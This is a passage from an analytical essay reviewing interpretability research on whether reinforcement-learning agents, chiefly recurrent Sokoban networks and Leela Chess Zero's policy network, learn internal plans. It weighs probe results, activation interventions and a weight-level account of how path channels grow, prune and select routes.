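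Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new versions of the network with an action for standing still. The penalty for a move was 0.1, and the penalty for standing still ranged from 0.1 down to 0.05. As the penalty for standing still fell, the agents stood still more often, yet the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still remained roughly constant. If the cycles were simply clumsy navigation, there would be no reason for standing still to replace them. The total should also have risen if the agents had merely been drawn to an action with a lower penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance of these versions as similar, although the share of levels they solved ranged from 70% down to 60%.

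These experiments make it very likely that most pacing serves to gain time. They do not show that the network represents this purpose. A probe for detecting whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Perhaps no push stands out until the network's computation has settled, and until then the agent makes small moves that cancel out. Training would preserve this pattern because pacing prevents disasters. As Heyes and Dickinson pointed out about reflexes, a behaviour can be useful without the animal wanting what it achieves.

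### Foraging with a limited view

In Sokoban the agent sees the whole board, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning in an environment more like an animal's. Their agents live in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and see only the 9 by 11 squares around them. They have to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where an agent has been eating them, so it has to leave and return later. At each step, the agent's reward depends on how many of its four reserves (health, food, drink and energy) are above half their maximum.

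The agents had networks with a recurrent layer of 512 units and trained for 3 billion steps with PPO, another model-free method. The researchers fixed the weights and placed the agents in arenas they had never seen. The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, and later returned to food patches by direct routes. Agents without memory often got stuck circling a small area and died much sooner.

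The team also analysed 7,978 choices about which patch to revisit, assuming the agent made each choice fifty steps before it ate there. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They also avoided patches where they had met more predators, but this effect was much smaller.

These agents' choices depended on what they had found in places that were now out of view. This shows memory, but not necessarily planning, because an agent could remember roughly where food was and head for the most recent good patch without predicting what would happen on the way or comparing routes. The widening loops are even weaker evidence of planning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the loops resemble the search paths of ants and bees, and suggest that simple control policies may be enough to produce them.

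The paper's main evidence that the agents look ahead comes from their activations. A linear decoder trained on these could predict an agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps ahead with better than chance accuracy. I would not put much weight on this.

First, reward alone did not produce the representation that the decoder used. The agents were also trained to report their own position, and when the researchers removed this objective, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance. The agents' performance in large arenas also fell, although their patterns of movement changed little. Second, an agent's present position is a fairly good guide to its later position even if the agent has no plan. An agent near the edge of the arena will probably be closer to the middle a hundred steps later.

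### Could rules of thumb explain the behaviour?

Almost all of these findings are compatible with the DRC having learned only rules of thumb. One such rule could identify dead ends, which matter because a box pushed into a blind corridor can never come out. A floor square with walls on three sides is a dead end, and so is any square whose only other exit leads to a dead end. A network with this rule would mark the last square of a blind corridor in the first round of computation and one more square in each further round.

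This network would benefit from thinking steps, especially on levels with long corridors. Waiting before a risky push would improve its results, so training might well teach it to pace. The rule would also work on new levels and with more boxes. Yet the network would never represent a move that it was going to make. I don't think this one rule could account for the DRC's performance on hard levels, but a large collection of similar rules might, and the behavioural results do not rule out such a collection.

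Theoretical work gives some reason to expect that a network with enough running time will learn more than shortcuts. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) treated policies as programs with limited running time. They proved that, for some tasks, the best policy under a tight limit matches the ideal policy throughout training but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. Without enough time to run the right algorithm, a policy can only learn heuristics that happen to fit the training tasks.

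The paper's experiments on 31 tasks are consistent with this. Recurrent networks usually performed better when they applied the same weights more times. They also did better on longer, unfamiliar tasks than ordinary feedforward networks or deep residual networks with up to five times as many weights.

This makes it more plausible that the DRC has learned something systematic, but a systematic algorithm does not have to involve planning. One task in these experiments was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours and the player has to produce a given pattern. The order of presses does not matter, so a player can find the right switches by solving a system of linear equations. A network that learned to do this would need more rounds for a larger grid, but it would not have to simulate presses or compare sequences of them.

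The agent's mistakes are no easier to interpret. On one level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the DRC push a box onto a target, remove it to make room for a second box, and then keep swapping the two indefinitely. They compare this failure to Sussman's anomaly, a well-known weakness of classical planning programs that work on one subgoal at a time. Since some genuine planners make this kind of mistake, the loop doesn't show that the agent fails to evaluate its plans.

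Behaviour can sometimes settle such questions, as outcome devaluation experiments did for rats. But none of the experiments on these networks changed what an outcome was worth. They gave the agent thinking steps, which change how long it computes, and new levels, but finishing a level was always worth 10 points.

ForageWorld comes closer, because food matters more to an agent that is running low on it. But the agents can read their own food reserves at every step, and they trained for billions of steps, during which they could experience both hunger and plenty. An agent that looks for food when the reading is low might be carrying out a response that training has linked to low readings.

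## Plans decoded and altered inside Sokoban agents

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on Sokoban for 250 million steps, then looked inside it for information about where it would later push each box. An agent that plays by rules of thumb does not need to represent this twenty moves ahead. They tested their three conditions for planning in turn by looking for the parts of a plan, watching how the plan developed, and changing it to see what the agent would do.

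### Two concepts for every square

In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares next to it, and the DRC has a separate memory for each square. Bush and colleagues therefore expected the network to store its plan as a map rather than as a list of moves. They looked for two concepts at each square. The agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the box push direction is the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each is one of the four directions or "never". Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label them only after the level was over. The labels can also change during play. For example, a square's agent approach direction becomes "never" once the agent has crossed it for the last time.

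The team trained probes on 3,000 levels of play and tested them on another 1,000. The table shows the probes' F1 scores, averaged over the five answers. The activation scores come from the network's third module for the agent's direction and its second module for the box's direction.

| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
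| Raw board, nine squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, one square | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Activations, nine squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the raw board gives a probe little information about where the agent will go. The nine-square baseline is a better comparison, and it still scores far below the probes trained on activations. Reading nine squares instead of one also improves the activation probes much less than the raw-board probes. This suggests that the network stores what it has computed about a square in the memory for that square.

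Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3) agent. They used the hard levels and left out the first five steps of each, when the plan was still forming. The probes reached an F1 of 86% for box directions and 72% for agent directions. The box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to a standard training level takes 30 steps.

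When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets. Early in a level, they often already showed a complete solution. The maps also contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. The boxes' routes had fewer mistakes than the agent's route, where the mistakes were mostly on stretches the agent would walk without pushing a box. The researchers think the network mainly plans routes for the boxes and adds the agent's walking where needed.

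### How the decoded plans develop

The network makes three passes, called ticks, per move. Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and watched plans develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Bush's team interpreted this as a search from both ends, although Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that the network searches at all.

The network dropped some bad early routes. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down through a corridor to a target in the middle of the board. This was the shortest route, but a box in that corridor would have blocked the agent from the side it had to push from, and from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor. In another level, the plan at first assigned two boxes to the same target. One of them could not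 reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the network had rerouted the other box.

These cases are the main evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. They are suggestive, but the researchers designed the levels to make plans easy to see, and the paper gives five examples of each kind but no count of how often such corrections happen.

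The researchers measured more systematically how plans improve by holding the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they compared the decoded plan with what the agent later did. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three modules. This shows only that the plan predicted the agent's behaviour better, which would also happen if the network were settling on a bad plan. But such thinking steps also help agents of this design solve more levels, so at least some of the changes must be improvements.

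Bush and colleagues then returned to the levels where pushing the near box onto its target seals a corridor with another box at the far end. They built 80 of these levels for each of several corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

This result alone fits the rule of thumb about dead ends equally well, but the decoded plans count against that explanation. At first, the plan had the agent walk straight into the near box and push it onto the target. During the thinking steps, a walking route grew backward from the far box towards the entrance. Once it reached the entrance, the plan changed so that the agent would push the near box out of the way. Marking dead ends would not require the network to build up the route the agent was going to walk.

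### Walls that appear and disappear

In five examples, the researchers also added a wall after the level had begun, blocking the route that the network had planned for a box. In all five, a new route appeared over the following steps. In one, the original plan was to push a box straight down to its target, and the new plan was to push it left, then down, then right.

The network was less reliable when the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route. It switched its plan to the shorter route in three of five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

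If the network always compared the available routes by length, it should have switched in all five cases. It seems to respond better when a route becomes impossible than when a better one becomes available, though ten examples are too few to be sure. The wall experiments also do not test whether the network represents value. A new wall changes what the agent can achieve by pushing in a certain direction, but not the value of getting the box onto the target. The equivalent experiment on a rat would change what the lever does rather than devalue the food.

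Plans also formed on boards with five or six boxes, although the agent had trained only with four. They even formed on boards that did not contain the agent, so the process that plans routes from boxes to targets evidently does not need an agent there to follow them. In some of these levels, the plan disappeared after many steps, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Making the agent take the longer route

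To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. In one kind, the agent could walk to the area with the boxes by either route. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets and the agent could push the fourth to its target by either route. The team made 25 levels of each kind and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection. Without interference, the agent took the short route.

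The researchers intervened by adding the probe's weights for particular answers to the activations at chosen squares. In one box level, the long route began with a push to the right. They added the weights for "right" at the square where the fourth box stood, and the weights for "never" at the squares along the short route. They kept adding the "never" weights at every step but stopped adding the "right" weights once the box had moved. After four steps, the decoded plan had changed to the long route.

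An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. The table shows the success rates when the researchers intervened on each module, using either the probe's weights or random numbers of similar size.

| Route and weights used | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
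| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often. Each figure is an average over five sets of random numbers. For the agent's route, the standard deviation was larger than the average in two of the three modules, so some sets must have worked in many levels and others in very few. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes divert the agent to the long one. The clearest contrast is for the box's route in the third module, where the probe's weights succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random numbers in only 4.1%.

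Marking every square of the short route "never" might work like an imaginary wall, which even an agent without a plan could turn away from. This explanation has some support for the agent's route. When the researchers left out the "never" marks and only encouraged the first move of the long route, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's route. The box results are therefore better evidence that the agent follows a plan, even though their percentages are lower.

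A further experiment avoids the objection. The team made 200 corridor-trap levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. This time they marked no square "never" and added only the weights for the agent stepping into the corridor, at the corridor entrance. When they did this in the second module, the agent very often pushed the near box aside and solved the level, as it did when given thinking steps.

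I find this intervention the most convincing because the researchers changed only the information about where the agent would walk later, and this changed what it did with a box now. A rule about which squares are dead ends would not explain that effect. A collection of rules could reproduce it only if some of them used the agent's own future moves to choose its current move, and those rules would amount to look-ahead.

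### Interventions on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether interventions would also work on ordinary hard levels, where departing from the agent's chosen move may be disastrous. They changed the activations at the current square of a box or the agent so that the probe would decode a different direction, then checked whether the box or agent moved that way.

Their method adjusts the size of the change to each case. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the desired direction, the probe's score for that direction is h·p, the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. The researchers raised this score to a chosen level α by the smallest possible change:

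h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

If the score is already above α, nothing changes. The intervention also set the scores for the other answers to zero so that the network would not represent two conflicting directions for the same square.

Over about 24,000 trials, boxes moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time. The agent itself did so only 7.1% of the time. The box interventions seemed to work only when the new direction did not lead to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall that it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore also calculated a best-case rate, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing such a dead end. This rate was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

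If the network resists ruinous pushes, some failed interventions are signs of evaluation rather than evidence against planning. But the best-case figures don't establish that it resists them, because at least one of three attempts will succeed more often than a single attempt even without resistance. If each direction had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives about 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. A better test would compare the success rates of harmful and harmless directions.

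The changes also tended not to last. When the researchers stopped steering the network toward a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. But when two options were equally good, they could make the agent stick to a particular plan.

### Why the success rates differ

It would be a mistake to compare the 49.3% with the 80.6% and conclude that plans matter less on hard levels. The two studies measured different things:

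- **The levels.** Bush and colleagues built levels in which the alternative route always worked. On the hard levels, a different push could make the level unsolvable.
- **The change.** They altered several squares and repeated the change over many steps, while Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the square where the box or the agent stood.
- **The measure of success.** In the first study, the agent had to finish the level by the longer route. In the second, a single move in the new direction was enough.

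The networks and probes also differed. The second study's probes read all three modules together, and the researchers did not report a comparison with random numbers alongside their success rates. Their 49.3% comes from a more demanding setting, but without that comparison we cannot tell how much of it arbitrary disturbances alone would have produced.

The results for the agent's own direction seem harder to reconcile, since Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent in over 90% of levels and Taufeeque and colleagues in only 7.1% of trials. A likely explanation is that the agent's walking mostly depends on its plan for the boxes. On a hard level, changing the agent's next step leaves the box plan intact, and the network can use that plan to restore the step. In Bush and colleagues' hand-made levels, both paths led to the same boxes, so the longer walk did not conflict with the box plan.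 The "never" weights also discouraged the agent from returning to the short path. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their probes to test the network on larger boards. The final layers of a DRC accept only one board size, so the team replaced them with simple probes that read the next move from the third module. Without further training of the modules, the altered network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. But it failed on every zigzag level of 16 by 16 squares or more, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

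### When the plans appear in training

If thinking steps help because they let the agent improve its plan, the agent should not benefit from them until it can represent a plan. Bush and colleagues tested this by saving a copy of their network every million training steps, up to 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them.

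The two measures were strongly correlated. Only the copies with well-developed plan representations gained reliably from extra time. The copies that could improve their decoded plans between the first and fifteenth ticks also tended to solve more levels with the extra time.

This is weaker evidence than the interventions. A network gets better at many things early in training, so two abilities can develop together without one depending on the other. The probes also predict what the agent will do, and a barely trained agent moves erratically, so its future may be hard to predict whatever its network represents. The link with the improvement over ticks is more informative, because that improvement is measured by comparing two plans from the same copy of the network, and the agent's erratic movement affects both.

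When Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network, most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They suggest that the network had become better at taking extra time when it was useful on medium levels, so the thinking steps added by the researchers helped less.

### Replication and other agents

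The two Sokoban studies support each other, but they are not fully independent, because they share an author and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the probes of Bush and colleagues. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own network, tested it on harder levels and intervened by a different method, so their finding that box plans affect behaviour is more than a repetition of the same experiment.

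In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether a group of AI research agents could rediscover published findings. For one task, they gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed internal plans, while withholding the results of Bush and colleagues and blocking internet access. They divided those results into 11 findings and counted how many appeared, with supporting experiments, in the agents' final reports.

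On average over three runs, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings. They recovered 99.1% of those about probing, 63.9% of those about how plans develop and 60.5% of those about interventions. They did not recover the finding that routes grow from both boxes and targets.

This is some evidence that an investigator starting from the network can reach the main probing results without being told which concepts to look for. However, Du and Chung set out to evaluate AI models as researchers, and their scoring rewarded agreement with the original paper. They acknowledge that the models may have seen its findings during training. Chung is an author of both papers. An independent replication would need a different team to train new networks and report any results that conflicted with the original findings.

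Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning beyond their main agent, in DRC agents that run their modules only once per move, in others that run them more often, and in a ResNet trained on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that affects behaviour in their own ResNet. A ResNet has no memory, so it has to work out any plan again before every move. A network therefore does not need the DRC's repeated passes and lasting memory to represent a plan.

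Bush and colleagues also applied their method to a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a small grid version of the arcade game, but they call the probing results preliminary. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits their method unusually well because the board has clear starting points and destinations, and a network with one memory per square can represent each part of a plan at the matching square. In an environment without such a layout, a network might store its plans in a form that these probes would miss, or it might not form plans at all.

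## How one Sokoban network builds its plans

Probes can show that a network holds a plan, but not how the network produced it. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial account of how the weights of the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 study turn a picture of the board into a route for each box. Because the weights stay the same while activations change with every board, an explanation in terms of weights can cover boards that nobody has looked at.

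### Path channels

Each of the network's three modules stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The first numbers from all the squares form a grid laid out like the board, as do the second numbers, and so on. Each grid is called a channel, and the three modules have 96 channels.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many track movement in a single direction. One is strongly active on squares from which a box will later move down, and others do the same for the other directions or for the agent's own steps. These channels, together with those that combine several directions, are the path channels.

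| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares a box will leave in a given direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares the agent will leave in a given direction | 10 |
| Combined paths | Two or more directions at once | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's immediate next move | 8 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 |

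The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A reader can trace a plan through them by starting at a box and checking which direction is active on its square. If it is "right", the reader moves one square to the right and checks again, continuing until the route reaches a target. Many channels are offset from the board by about a square, and some mark a path with negative numbers, so the reader has to correct for both. Below, "positive" means that a square is marked as part of a path. Long routes need no more space per square than short ones, which suits a network that repeats the same computation everywhere.

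Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, so one arrow per square is not always enough. The network handles this with separate channels for the near and the more distant future, divided at roughly ten steps. While the first box still has to cross, the second box's direction is active only in a long-term channel. Once the first box has gone, the second box's direction moves to a short-term channel. The earlier probes could not have revealed this, because they covered only the next time a box would leave each square.

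The network then converts the box plan into a plan for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so one set of weights copies each "down" mark for a box into an agent channel, one square higher. The agent channels also compute the agent's path to the box. Finally, the next-action channels extract the direction at the agent's square and spread it over the whole board, where the last layers of the network read it.

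### How a path grows and disappears

The weights that connect one channel to another come in small blocks called kernels. A kernel takes one channel's values on a square and its eight neighbours, and computes a contribution to another channel's value on that square. The network applies the same kernel at every square.

Paths begin in the encoder, which processes the picture of the board before the three modules do. Because the encoder has no nonlinear steps, the researchers could merge its weights with the ones that follow into a single nine-by-nine-square kernel and see directly what it detects. For a "right" channel, the merged kernel typically marks squares to the right of a box, where pushing right would move it, and squares to the left of a target, from which pushing right would bring a box to the target. The network therefore starts with short segments at both ends of a possible route.

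Plan extension kernels lengthen these segments. If "right" is active on a square, a forward kernel increases "right" activity on the square to its right, and a backward kernel does the same on the square to its left. Other kernels make turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it, then turn.

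Negative activation stops the extension kernels from carrying a path through walls and past targets. At those places, the encoder and the channels that mark fixed objects subtract from the path channels, which cancels what the extension kernels add.

The same kernels can also erase unpromising paths, which is called pruning, so pruning requires no separate mechanism. A kernel multiplies its input, so it passes on negative values as well as positive ones. If a path leads into a dead end and the value on its last square becomes negative, the backward kernel passes some of that negative value to the square before, then to the one before that, until the whole segment is erased. Forward kernels can likewise erase a path from its beginning.

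To test this, the researchers found negative values next to squares on a planned path and made them positive. If a negative value had been weakening its neighbour, this change should stop the weakening. The weakening stopped in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term figure is low because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions. This is plausible, but they did not check it by filtering out those cases.

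### Two equal routes, tick by tick

A small, idealised example shows how the parts work together. It has a single module, its paths grow by exactly one square per tick, and its weights are invented.

For example, suppose a four-by-four block of squares has a box in the top left corner, a target in the bottom right corner, and walls on the middle four squares. Open floor surrounds the block, so the agent can get behind the box wherever it needs to. The box has two shortest routes to the target, either down three squares and then right three, or right three and then down three. Squares are written as (row, column), so the box is on (1,1) and the target is on (4,4).

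- **Start.** The encoder marks both "down" and "right" on the box's square. It also marks "right" on (4,3) and "down" on (3,4), the two squares from which a single push reaches the target.
- **Tick 1.** Forward kernels add "down" on (2,1) and "right" on (1,2). Backward kernels add "right" on (4,2) and "down" on (2,4).
- **Tick 2.** Forward kernels add "down" on (3,1) and "right" on (1,3). Backward kernels add "right" on (4,1) and "down" on (1,4). The segments now meet at the corners, and both routes are complete.

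The routes conflict only on the box's square, where "down" and "right" are both active. Channels for different directions inhibit each other there, while each also reinforces itself. Let D be the activation of "down" on that square and R the activation of "right". At each tick,

D′ = 1.6D − 0.5R

R′ = 1.5R − 0.5D

with both values kept between −1 and 1. The slightly larger 1.6 breaks the tie. If both directions start at 0.40, they develop as follows:

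| Tick | "Down" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.16 |

At first the gap hardly grows, but each gain for "down" reduces "right" further. By tick 5 the value for "right" on the box's square is negative, and the forward kernels begin to carry it along the losing route.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level of this kind for the real network. Both routes were visible by the second tick, "down" won on the box's square at the sixth, and the segments kept growing until the eighth. The network therefore chose before both routes had finished growing, unlike in the idealised version. As in that version, "down" won because it reinforced itself slightly more than "right" did. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, neither route suppressed the other and both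 stayed active, which is good evidence that those kernels make the selection. Only short-term channels inhibit each other in this way, so a route stored for later survives while the network chooses what to do now.

### Testing the account

Labelling channels by eye is risky because people who expect to see paths are likely to see them. The researchers therefore checked the labels by trying to reproduce each channel's activations from simple facts about the level. For the box-movement channels, the reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations when they used facts about both the present board and future moves, but only 0.21 when they used the present board alone. These channels evidently carry information about future moves, although the reconstructions leave much of their activity unexplained.

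A second test asked whether the network relies on what these channels store from one move to the next. The researchers replaced the activations of a group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This erases anything older while leaving the immediate computation in place. On medium levels, the effects were:

- **All 59 path channels:** the solve rate fell by 57.6%.
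- **The other 37 channels:** it fell by 10.5%.
- **A random 37 of the path channels:** it fell by 41.3%.

The last figure matters because erasing 59 channels would probably do more damage than erasing 37, whatever the channels contained. When equal numbers were erased, losing the memory in path channels was still about four times as harmful. But the 10.5% is too large to ignore, and it means that something outside the identified plan also helps the network from one move to the next.

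The third test, on 10,000 steps of play, was whether changing the channels made the agent move accordingly. The table also gives the scores of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
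| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The first two scores are the least informative, because those channels come just before the output and changing them is close to choosing the move directly. The box-movement score is better evidence of planning, but the test was lenient because, as with the best-case rates in 2024, an intervention succeeded if it could produce any of the alternative moves. The improvement over the probes is also hard to judge, since the probe scores came from hard levels and the later study used medium levels unless it stated otherwise. The agent-movement channels scored lower at least partly because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included steps on which it was pushing one.

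### Repairing a failure on large boards

The extension kernels may explain why the network failed in the 2024 study on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. On a 40 by 40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the path activations fade as the path grew, until the path could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, where paths never needed to be much longer.

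Suppose, as an invented example, that each square passes 80% of its activation to the next. After 15 squares, 3.5% is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares.

Without retraining the network, the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the modules' memory by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, and a different 40 by 40 level that it had failed to solve before. A factor of 1.4 was too high on the 40 by 40 board. The plan got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer abandon bad paths, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. In the invented example, a factor of 1.4 would make each square pass on 112% of what it received, so even a useless path would grow stronger with distance.

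This is strong support for the account, because the researchers used it to diagnose a failure and then fixed it with a single scaling factor. But they scaled all the kernels that carry the memory forward, including many that do not extend paths. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. Either those other kernels contribute to planning in ways nobody has described, or growth and suppression have to increase together.

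### Other training runs

A network might learn this method by accident, so the researchers trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each one predicted future moves. On the original network, these labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones (F1 of 73.7%). All four new networks had short-term and long-term path channels, between 28 and 36 channels for box and agent movements, and similar extension kernels. Most also showed self-reinforcement and mutual inhibition. The method therefore seems to be a stable result of training this design on Sokoban. No comparable weight-by-weight account exists for the ResNet, which also represents plans but has no memory in which a path could grow from one move to the next.

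Saved copies of the original network show when selection between paths appeared. The researchers compared the average weight s from each direction's channel to itself with the average weight c between different directions, using the measure

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

The measure rose from about −1 early in training to +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through. It equals +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small they are, so the jump shows only that the weights had acquired the right signs. Their sizes kept increasing long afterwards. The timing fits the 2024 finding that most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million steps of training.

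### Part of a transition model

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model. They link a push to the right with the next square to the right, and together with the stopping signals they prevent a path from continuing into a wall. The weights that copy box paths to the agent also reflect that the agent must stand behind a box to push it. The network learned these regularities only because they helped it earn reward, without being trained to predict them.

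Given any board and move, a full model would also represent the whole resulting board, with the agent and all four boxes in their new places, and could then predict the next board from that one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no unified state of this kind, and describe the network as treating each box separately. This is a serious limitation in Sokoban, because whether a push is possible depends on where the other boxes are by then and on whether the agent can reach the correct side of the box. The network often gets these things right, but the kernels described so far do not explain how.

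A full transition model would also separate prediction from choice, so it could predict where a push would lead even if the push were a bad move. In the path channels, however, a single number represents both whether a box could continue through a square and how strongly the network favours that route. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this strength as a kind of value and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The kernels can contain part of a transition model whether or not that interpretation is right.

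A partial model may be enough for planning as Bush and colleagues define it, since they accept any way of predicting consequences. A path that fades because it runs into a wall involves a limited prediction of this kind.

### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues interpreted the plans they decoded as something like a parallel bidirectional search. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues held the opposite view, with what they called low confidence. They saw the network replace one route with another, but they never found two plans represented at the same time, or any mechanism that compared the values of plans. A network that keeps correcting a single rough plan could have produced everything they saw.

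The weights settle part of this disagreement. The forward and backward kernels confirm that routes grow from both ends, which Bush and colleagues could only infer from the arrows on the board. In the level with two equal routes, two plans are active at once, and one suppresses the other through connections that the researchers could cut. Their informal notes also describe a channel that marks all possible paths to targets and is "probably doing search" in the first steps.

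It is still disputed whether this selection compares plans by their predicted value, as the 2024 definition of search requires. Another experiment in the later paper suggests that the network uses a cruder criterion. The researchers wrote two routes for one box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. Both routes reached the target, and the network kept the longer one, because that route's activation was stronger when it got there. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

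So the network seems to select whichever route connects first or most strongly, without comparing lengths. In normal play this is usually the shorter route, since paths grow about one square at a time. The breadth-first search algorithm finds shortest paths in a similar way. It spreads outwards evenly and stops when it reaches the goal, without comparing finished routes. If that counts as search, so does the way this network finds a route for a single box. It is still unclear whether the network's method meets the stricter 2024 definition.

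The two-route experiments do not settle whether the network searches through solutions to a whole level, because they involved one box at a time. Finding a route for one box across a small grid is easy, and Sokoban is hard because the boxes interfere with each other. The experiments do not show the network holding two complete solutions, with different orders of pushes or different assignments of boxes to targets, and choosing between them. Bush and colleagues did see the network reassign a box when two were heading for the same target, but nobody has traced that change to particular weights.

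Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, attends to another and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but the researchers cannot say how or when it decides to switch boxes. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. The 21 unlabelled channels may be involved, since some of them seem to matter on harder levels. Sometimes a slight change to the shape of an obstacle, or to where the agent stands, leads the network to a different plan without improving its play.

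## Look-ahead in a chess engine's policy network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine that competes with Stockfish to be the strongest chess program. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible future positions, but the network can also play without the search. Given a position, it computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass and plays the most probable one. In some positions, this policy network represents moves several turns ahead and uses them to choose its current move. It learned to do this from training examples produced by a search that used the rules of chess, whereas the Sokoban agents learned from reward alone.

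### Learning from a search

Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions that could follow from the present one. The rules of chess determine the board after each move. The network's policy head guides which moves the search explores, and its value head predicts the outcome of the game from each position the search reaches. A move gets more visits if the policy head rates it highly or if it leads to better predicted outcomes, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

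Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain how the policy head learns from this. Leela plays games against itself with the search running, and the visit counts become the training target. If v(m) is the share of visits that went to move m, and π(m) is the probability that the policy head gives to m, training reduces

−Σ v(m) log π(m)

where the sum runs over all legal moves. This quantity is smallest when the two sets of numbers match. For example, if 450 of 600 visits go to one move, 120 to another and 30 to a third, the network learns to output 75%, 20% and 5%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the process as distilling the play of a network with search back into the network.

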